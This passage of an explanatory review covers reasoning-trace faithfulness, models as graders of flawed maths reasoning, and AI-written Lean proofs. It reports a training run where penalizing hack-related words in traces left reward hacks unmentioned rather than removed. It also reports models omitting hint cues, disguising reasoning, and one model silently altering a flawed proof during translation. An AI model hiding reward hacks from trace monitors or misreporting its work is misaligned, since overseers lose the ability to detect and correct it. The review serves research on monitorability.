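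Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. While hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126:

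| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this rough calculation, silent hacks quadrupled while acknowledged ones fell by only a tenth, so someone who searched the traces for hacking-related words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The penalty did not make hacks rarer, and it changed what the model wrote much more than its behavior.

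In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the trace, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their traces.

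Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It warns that later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected traces, and adds that Anthropic's own risk assessment did not depend much on being able to monitor the traces.

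### Whether leaving out a cue is unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that researchers trust reasoning traces too much. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, so any readable explanation has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint doesn't deny that the hint influenced the answer. They also note that a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint affected the answer.

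To find out whether models could mention the cue if they had more chances, they sampled 128 responses per question from three small models. They calculated the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue. If each explanation does so independently with probability q, this is

faithful@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With the professor's hint, the figure for Gemma-3-4B rose to nearly 90% at k = 16. The researchers take the rise as a sign that many omissions are due to incompleteness. But the formula rises with k whenever q is above zero. If a model mentions the professor in only 13% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is already 89%, and a user normally reads only one explanation. For the other two models the figure stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual patterns, extra attempts hardly raised it.

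A different experiment is more persuasive. If a model settled on the hinted answer at once and then made up a justification, the written reasoning would have no effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes by which a cue could act. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the original question, xₕ the question with the cue, c the original reasoning and cₕ the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the cue, without mentioning it. Then, averaged over the questions,

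direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 10% with the original question and reasoning. Adding only the cue to the question raises p to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Pasting in only the new reasoning instead raises it to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. In the real experiment with the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions, so the reasoning helped to produce the answer even though it didn't mention the cue.

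This fits the account in *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, where a cue biases many small choices in the reasoning while each step still looks plausible. If so, the text is part of how the model reaches its answer, which counts against the idea that the model invented it afterwards. It is still a poor report, because the reader sees the arguments that the cue favoured without learning that there was a cue.

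### When a model needs the text

A model can use a cue like "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" without writing anything down, so it has little need to mention the professor, but it may have to work through a more complicated cue in its trace. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, and others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle in an email to find it.

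METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a large Qwen 3 model on maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten and that required a number instead of a choice among options. A model can reach the hinted answer in the multiple-choice tests by guessing, but a correct answer to one of these problems was strong evidence that the model had used the clue.

The result depended on the definition of faithfulness. The strict definition requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed to do this even with complex clues. The relaxed definition requires only that the trace show every major step in working out the clue. Among 21,272 responses to clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

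METR illustrates the difference with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace, a model might say the clue came from a dream, multiply 8 by 2, and later add 7 to get 23. The trace passes the relaxed test because it includes the whole calculation, but it misstates where the calculation came from. It is useful for learning how the model got 23, but misleading about whether the model had permission to use its source.

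METR also gave the traces to another model, OpenAI's o3, without the clues. o3 identified 99.3% of the responses that had relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It detected 99% of the cases even when the clues were so simple that the solver never needed to write about them. The difficulty of the problems probably helped, because a right answer is suspicious when the trace contains no working solution. That sign would be missing from the 87 valid explanations that Richards and colleagues found, because the model could write a proper solution whether or not it had used one.

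The prompts also included special instructions to use the clues, which METR added because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. These instructions may also have led the models to mention the clues more often. The findings held up only to a modest extent when people tried to prompt the models into disguising their reasoning. Some newer models may be better at disguising it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its trace, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

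### Disagreement between faithfulness tests

Other tests change the explanation instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) altered a model's reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is altered, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava applied two further tests to explanations that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the explanation with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget one step at a time and counted the explanation as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer the model gave without written reasoning. For every kind of hint and question, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B explanations they could check this way passed the forgetting test.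 Pass rates for Gemma-3-4B were consistently lower. With the professor's hint, only 20% to 40% of Llama-3.2-3B's explanations passed the three-dots test. The researchers later included reasoning models and again found that many explanations failed the hint test but passed other tests.

The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. A professor's opinion might prompt an argument that leads the model to its answer. An explanation that gives the argument but omits the professor fails the hint test, but it can pass the three-dots test because the answer depends on the argument. An explanation that mentions the professor and then adds pages of irrelevant reasoning would pass the hint test but could fail the three-dots test.

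The same test can give different results depending on how mentions of the hint are counted. Young cites a comparison in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses produced faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints that appeal to a user's or expert's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Small differences between models in separate studies may therefore come from the counting method.

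The choice of test also matters to people who use faithfulness scores to select explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness metrics to select a model's explanations as examples for later prompts. The metrics' scores differed enough to change which explanations were selected and how much those examples helped. Choosing higher-scoring explanations improved performance only slightly on average, and made it worse for some models and tasks.

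## Tests of whether models can tell sound reasons from unsound ones

A model that doesn't detect a missing step in an argument will probably leave similar gaps in the explanations it writes. Developers also use language models to grade other models' solutions, and training then makes highly graded solutions more probable. If the grader gives bad reasoning high grades, training makes bad reasoning more probable too.

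Most grading tests can't isolate the ability to tell sound reasons from unsound ones. A model grading a solution could ignore the steps, solve the problem itself and compare answers, and it would still pass most sound solutions and fail most unsound ones. This shortcut fails only when bad reasoning leads to a right answer.

### Right answers with damaged reasoning

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* introduces a set of 1,001 such solutions, called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, or VAIR. The researchers took school and competition maths problems with correct solutions, introduced one of four flaws into each, and checked the results by hand. The coat problem illustrates all four:

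| Flaw | Version for the coat that costs 54 pounds |
|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question no longer gives the size of the first cut, but the solution still uses 25%. |
| Shuffled steps | The solution subtracts 6 from 60 before it explains where either number comes from. |
| Missing step | The solution goes from 60 to 54 without calculating the second cut. |
| Circular reasoning | The coat costs 54 pounds because 54 is the only price that agrees with the two cuts. |

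The researchers also used two control sets of 861 solutions each, one in which the reasoning and the answer were both right and one in which both were wrong. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The researchers counted a grade as correct if a flawless solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. They also gave the grading task to 195 people in the United States.

| Task | Nine reasoning models | People |
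|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Grade bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Grade bad reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On the flawed solutions with right answers, OpenAI's o1 from 2024 scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. The models caught most circular arguments, but many overlooked shuffled steps and all did poorly at detecting missing ones.

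Gemini 3 Flash had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have recognized its style instead of the errors. To test this, the researchers had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. Five models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

Graders with such error rates could reward flawed reasoning in training. Suppose that half of the solutions with right answers are flawed and that the grader passes 95% of the sound ones. If it passes 48.4% of the flawed solutions, as GPT-5 did, about 34% of the rewarded solutions will be flawed. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 16.6%, about 15% will be flawed. If the grader checked only the final answer, 50% would be flawed.

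### A circular solution with full marks

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. The circular solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency", then asserts that the number must be 20 because any other number would contradict the description. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution 3 out of 3. The model treated it as equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which the solution never states, and called the invented principles unnecessary but harmless.

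The researchers classify this as explaining away a flaw, but the grade is easier to defend than that suggests. Amid the jargon, the solution contains a correct check of the answer, that 20, doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60, and only one number can pass it. A strict teacher would still take marks off for the invented laws.

### Looking for the cause

The researchers attribute the low scores to an *answer confirmation bias*, meaning that a grader is more likely to accept the reasoning once it has confirmed the final answer. They looked for this bias in the graders' reasoning traces and in the internal activity of four open models.

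Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the traces for how each grader worked. One label recorded whether the grader solved the problem independently or followed the solution step by step. The other recorded whether it missed the flaw, noticed something odd but excused it, or penalized it. When the answer was right, graders often solved the problem first and then missed or excused the flaw. When the answer was wrong, they rarely excused it.

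These labels are only rough evidence. The researchers labeled 100 traces themselves, and their labels for the way of working matched Haiku's in 73, compared with about 51 expected by chance. Haiku's instructions also defined independent solving as confirming the answer and then glossing over the steps, which built part of the conclusion into the label. For closed models, Haiku was given only summaries of the traces.

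A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether a network's internal activity contains a given piece of information. The researchers recorded this activity as a list of numbers h, just after the model had read a solution and before it began grading. The probe calculates

probability that the reasoning is valid = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training examples were sound solutions that the model had passed and flawed solutions that it had rejected. On new examples of these two kinds, the probe for GPT-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time. On flawed solutions that the model had passed, it was right less than half the time. The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

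However, the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning, since the two always matched in its training examples. It would then misclassify exactly the solutions that had fooled the model, regardless of why they had fooled it. Based on GPT-oss-20B's detection rates, solutions with shuffled or missing steps made up about 77% of the flawed solutions it passed but only 27% of those it rejected, so a probe that had learned to recognize the pompous style of the circular solutions would also fail on the flawed solutions the model passed.

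Two of the probe results are hard to reconcile. Even when its training examples included flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted, the probe did little better than chance on solutions of that kind. But in a separate analysis, a probe trained on the same three groups recognized 84.0% of shuffled solutions, while the model rejected only 22.8%. If the probe had been perfect on the solutions the model rejected and at chance on the rest, it would have recognized only about 61%. The first result suggests that the model lacks the information needed to detect the flaws, and the second that it has the information but doesn't use it.

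*Causal patching* changes a model's internal activity rather than only observing it. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had graded as correct and made copies with the final answer raised by 1. They saved the model's activity at the answer in each copy, inserted it while the model was reading the original, and let the model finish grading. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

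| Model | Wrong answer written in the text | Activity replaced in all layers | Activity replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

This is good evidence that the final answer affects the verdict. It is weaker evidence that a right answer keeps the model from detecting bad reasoning, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution. In one example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a patched algebra solution because a coefficient should have been 21 instead of 22, but it still did not flag the empty argument. A better test would remove the answer line, as Zollicoffer and colleagues did with their detectors. If the model then detected more flaws, the right answer had probably kept it from detecting them before.

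### How fair the comparison with people is

People were only 6.3 points less accurate at grading flawed solutions with right answers than at solving problems, a far smaller drop than the models showed. But people saw only problems derived from GSM8K, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People also made more mistakes than the models on every other task, so their accuracy had less room to drop.

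The size of the drop also does not measure how well people or models tell good solutions from bad ones. The average of the scores for sound solutions and for flawed solutions with right answers is 78.8% for people, at most 74.1% for GPT-5 and at least 84.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models distinguished good reasoning from bad more accurately than these participants did, even with harder problems included.

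People were close to chance on missing steps, which suggests that they either overlooked the gaps or didn't consider them serious. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the student must find the distance between the stops. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gives the answer, 25, without showing the subtraction. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks on the grounds that the student must have subtracted 15 "internally". The rubric said to penalize logical leaps, but none of its six worked examples gave a leap as the reason for a low grade, so a grader might reasonably have decided that this subtraction was too obvious to need writing out.

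Experts and models also disagree about how much a proof may leave out. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined the 17 cases in which a cheaper automatic checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and found that GPT-5.4 was right in 13. Many of the proofs that the cheaper checker wrongly accepted were incomplete but used an approach that could have worked. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a model judge made the opposite mistake, calling a valid proof incomplete because it used a theorem that the question hadn't mentioned.

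### Verdicts with and without a reason

Formal logic largely avoids this dispute because exact rules determine which steps are allowed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models 300 proofs in a simple formal language, half of them correct. The proofs averaged about 31 lines and had no final number to check. A model had to decide whether each proof was correct and, if not, identify the first error and its type. The first score below counts only the verdict, and the second also requires the model to identify the right error.

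| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

Models have to identify an error only when a proof is incorrect, so nearly all of the difference comes from the 150 incorrect proofs. The ten-point difference for o3 means that it rejected about 30 proofs, a fifth of the incorrect ones, without correctly identifying the error. GPT-4o did this for about 84, more than half. Its score of 51% for verdicts alone is no better than chance.

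A right verdict with a faulty error report is not always a guess, although Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the score for verdicts alone "guessing only". A model can find the right line and still label a logical error as a syntax error. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost its points this way, since it never singled out the wrong error in a proof it had rightly rejected. Weaker models had more serious problems. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof and then, in its report of the supposed error, concluded that the proof was correct.

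The best models can check short formal proofs very well, but even they struggled when proofs ran to hundreds of lines with more deeply nested assumptions. Models also often wrote proofs containing steps they rejected when asked about them separately, so being able to recognize a bad step doesn't always keep a model from writing one.

### Grading olympiad proofs

Graders of proofs in ordinary language must also judge which steps an argument may leave out. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models as graders of olympiad proofs written by other models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

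When graders accepted flawed proofs, they often repeated the faulty step as if it were sound or supplied a missing argument themselves. One of the researchers' prompts uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repair. With twelve such prompts, GPT-oss-120B found the right error at least once in 137 of 140 flawed proofs.

This suggests that the model can find most errors when told where to look, but a grader that rejected any proof that drew a single objection would be far too strict. If each of twelve prompts wrongly rejected 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, the grader would reject 72% of correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a separate grader that makes twelve calls and accepts a proof if at least eight approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

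Telling models to grade more strictly can make them less accurate. One prompt that required step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3%.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) studies the grading of proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. Its system, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and combines five separate grades. ProofGrader's grades differed from experts' grades by 0.93 points on average.

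ProofGrader sometimes gave too many points to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor omissions. But when the researchers examined 50 solutions with large disagreements, they found grades were too low about as often as too high (12.2% and 10.8%). Some sound proofs lost points for an early slip that didn't matter, or for leaving out trivial details.

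For proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 2, o3's grades were an average of 1.7 points too high when it had no reference solution or marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points even with both documents, but it slightly underrated o3's. Using a model like this to grade its own work during training could reinforce its mistakes.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, set an even harder test. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, producing 48 solutions, and compared the models' grades with those of experts. Their measure of agreement penalizes large differences more heavily:

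agreement = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The weights grow with the square of the difference, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

These scores don't directly contradict the high accuracy in the formal logic test. An olympiad grader has to find an error and also decide how many points to deduct for it. The sample is also small, and the planted errors are in otherwise polished human solutions. Still, a newly written proof usually has no marking scheme, so the lower score is more relevant to checking new work.

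A model's judgment of its own explanations isn't an independent check either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write sound or deliberately flawed explanations and later judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the instruction and the later judgment averaged 0.79 when the answer and the reason were both meant to be wrong, and 0.58 when a wrong reason was meant to support a right answer. The questions covered medicine, finance and other subjects, so the pattern in VAIR may extend beyond maths. Some models may have failed to write a wrong reason when asked, which would lower the score even if they judged the reason correctly.

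Across a wider set of tests, more self-consistent models also repeated more medical mistakes that doctors had identified. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict how often the model made mistakes about that concept.

### Whether rewarding answers causes the problem

The researchers behind VAIR suggest that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models better at producing answers than at judging reasons. The argument has three steps:

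1. Outcome-based training rewards neither valid steps nor the detection of invalid ones.
2. A model trained this way learns to judge a solution by solving the problem and comparing answers.
3. This method accepts bad reasoning whenever the final answer is right.

Outsiders don't know how much of the newest closed models' training is outcome-based. Such training can reward finding errors, because a model that catches its own miscalculation is more likely to get the right answer. Lee and colleagues found many such checks in reasoning traces.

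A narrower and more plausible claim is that training gives little reward for noticing flaws that don't change the answer. This would explain why models overlook shuffled and missing steps, but not why they usually catch circular reasoning, which also leaves the answer unchanged.

The evidence that models learn to solve the problem and compare answers comes mainly from the labeled traces and the patching experiment, which have the weaknesses already described. Comparing answers would certainly miss the flaws in VAIR, because the researchers built the set so that it would. But they didn't compare models trained in different ways, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether training causes models to rely on comparing answers.

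Claude Fable 5 does better at this task than o1, which shows that reasoning models don't have to be as bad at it as o1 was. The researchers suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve how models evaluate reasoning. The developers haven't disclosed enough to establish whether they changed the rewards, added examples of flawed solutions or did something else.

Three process reward models, which developers train to score each step, and another grading model called Jev scored only 41.6% to 67.8% on VAIR, and they detected 18% to 49% of missing steps. These results suggest that answer-only rewards aren't the whole problem, since process reward models should do much better if they were.

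The final answer may still have influenced their training. Developers often label a step automatically by having a language model continue from it many times:

step score = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

Suppose a solution to the coat problem jumps from 60 to 54. A strong model continuing from there will keep the right answer nearly every time, so the faulty step gets a score close to 1. The researchers suggest this as one reason for the failures. Another is that the models may judge each step too much in isolation and miss how it depends on earlier ones. Testing a process reward model trained only on human judgments of each step would help tell these explanations apart.

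The olympiad results also suggest that confirming the answer is only part of the problem. Many of those questions require a proof and have no separate answer to confirm, but graders still repeated faulty steps and filled in missing ones. Skill at producing arguments could itself cause these errors, if a model that easily supplies a missing step treats it as already there.

Models can also be trained to judge whole proofs. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that such training made an 8-billion-parameter model better at rejecting three kinds of flawed proof. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on proofs with planted errors. When the model had a marking scheme, this training raised its agreement with the reference grades from 0.36 to 0.47. Without one, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance.

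These improvements show that training on flawed proofs can help, but they don't show that rewarding models for right answers caused the weakness. To test that, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same problems, rewarding one only for right answers and the other for both right answers and valid reasoning, and then have both grade the VAIR solutions.

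## Machine-checked proofs that lack a readable explanation

In autumn 2026, language models answered some of the most famous questions in mathematics without explaining the answers in a way people could follow. First Proof's referees had to read an argument before they could pass it, but a computer can check a proof that nobody has read, so mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true long before anyone can explain why.

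### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The author writes both the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or previously checked theorems. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of about 250,000 theorems, definitions and other items. A proof that passes is valid and complete, because the kernel never fills in a gap as a human or model grader might.

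Checking a proof by machine doesn't establish that the theorem means what people take it to mean, and it doesn't supply a reason a person could follow. A Lean user could express the coat's price after successive discounts of 25% and 10% as 80 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.10) = 54, and Lean would accept it. Lean would also accept 80 × (1 − 0.35) = 52, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong price, so somebody has to compare the formula with the question. In both cases the whole proof can be one command that tells Lean to do the calculation, which explains nothing to a child learning percentages.

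On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them as whether the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions on many of the results OpenAI released in October. That release contained 722 manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, according to *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026).

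### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to any large number stays as close as possible to a simple estimate.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, roughly seven times the size of Mathlib. No paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet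 QbitAI, that only one of the files contained any comments.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct. They went through Buzzard's four questions:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
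- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, if standard set theory is sound.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the kernel nanoda checked all 1,484,729 items that the theorems depend on. Nanoda took less than 28 minutes in the checks reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Reading 250,000 pages at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take a person about 2,600 days.

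The code establishes the answer, so this proof doesn't add to the gap between answering and justifying, but it is hard to read. Another proof of the same hypothesis, posted the same day, had the opposite problem. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

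### Attempts to explain the proof

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists three results announced the same day, in order of how "digested" they were. Two of them are about the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They establish that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, even with no outside force.

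| Result | Written account on 20 November | Lean proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in the Euler equations | A proof that people can read | Yes |
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations | Technically readable and clear in its general strategy, but not yet properly written | Yes |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | None | Yes |

All three results have a Lean proof, but they differ in how much a mathematician can learn from them. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but pointed out that people can at least ask Alpöge about it.

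Readers worked out the overall plan quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three steps:

1. Certain combinations of sums over the primes up to x stay below a bound that grows only slightly faster than √x. This holds throughout long stretches of the number line, and such stretches exist arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push such a sum over the bound, so there are no zeros there.
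3. The function has a symmetry that reflects one side of the line onto the other, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third steps use well-understood mathematics. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the bound.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide to the case of the zeta function with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, and proves the estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright.

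The guide is much easier to read than the Lean code, but it is incomplete. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the thirteen hypotheses, but not why those hypotheses are true. It also restates parts of the proof in the language of classical number theory. The kernels checked only the code, so no Lean check would detect a restatement that changed the meaning.

### How much of the length was needed

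A community project called rh-trim first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems never use. According to Jay, this could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument is only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted two editions of a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Six kernels accepted the compact edition in Rubinstein's tests.

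| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks | Code compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 14.7 million | 17.4 million | 100% |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 2.0% |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 0.5% |

If deleting unused code had worked, it would have left about 13.5 million lines. The compact edition is 178 times shorter than that. So almost every line of the original contributed to its proof, but at least 99% of the length was unnecessary for proving the theorem.

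The line counts can't show why the proof got shorter. The rewriting may have removed repetition, replaced special cases with general facts, or found shorter mathematical arguments. Somebody may still find a proof shorter than 76,000 lines.

The readable edition has four times as much code as the compact one, along with documentation and a navigation guide. Jay uses the original's ratio of lines to pages to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The same calculation gives about 5,100 pages for the readable edition. Both editions prove the same theorems, so the estimate depends heavily on how dense the code is.

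### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

The Riemann proof came without a written version. When a result has both a written proof and a Lean proof, checking the Lean proof does not verify the written one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a smooth flow can break down, and released a manuscript together with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they do not contain the same argument.

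They first demonstrate the problem with school algebra. The task is to prove that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra received an incorrect proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

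One estimate in OpenAI's manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate, for pressure, has a different bound and a different method of proof in Lean.

These mismatches are not evidence that the manuscript is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about its correctness. The stronger estimate of the two can be tested by hand. It depends on a sum over points in a two-dimensional grid, where a point at distance r contributes about 1/r³. The number of points at that distance grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about

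r × 1/r³ = 1/r²

and the sum of these contributions is finite. Provided that an earlier bound in the manuscript holds, four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses five because it takes a different route.

The way models write Lean proofs makes such differences likely. A model writes code using the text as a guide, then runs the checker and revises the code until it passes. Nothing in this loop rewards staying close to the text, and if the text contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

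Bastounis and colleagues also claim that no program can translate every mathematical text into Lean without ever changing its meaning. They prove that this would be harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no computer can solve in every case.

Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial if n exists, but no program can decide for every equation whether such an n exists. For example, x₁ + x₂ = n always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n meets the definition. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets r = 1, and Lean accepts a statement about a number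 that the textbook did not define.

The claim covers every possible text, so a particular paper may still be translatable. Human translators can't decide all such cases either, but they can often write "if such a number exists" into the Lean statement and leave the question open.

Ordinary mistakes in translation are a more immediate concern. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked items. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of these books. Meta counted 56% of the book's target statements as translated, but the user could not find a translated statement without a fatal error.

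### Compression into reusable lemmas

A mathematician who needs a fact in several places usually proves it once, as a *lemma*, and cites it from then on. This saves space and gives the reader a named idea to remember. The savings multiply when lemmas build on other lemmas. Suppose that the first lemma in a chain takes one line and that each later one uses the lemma before it twice. Without any lemmas to cite, the proof of the nth would take

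expanded length = 2ⁿ⁻¹ lines

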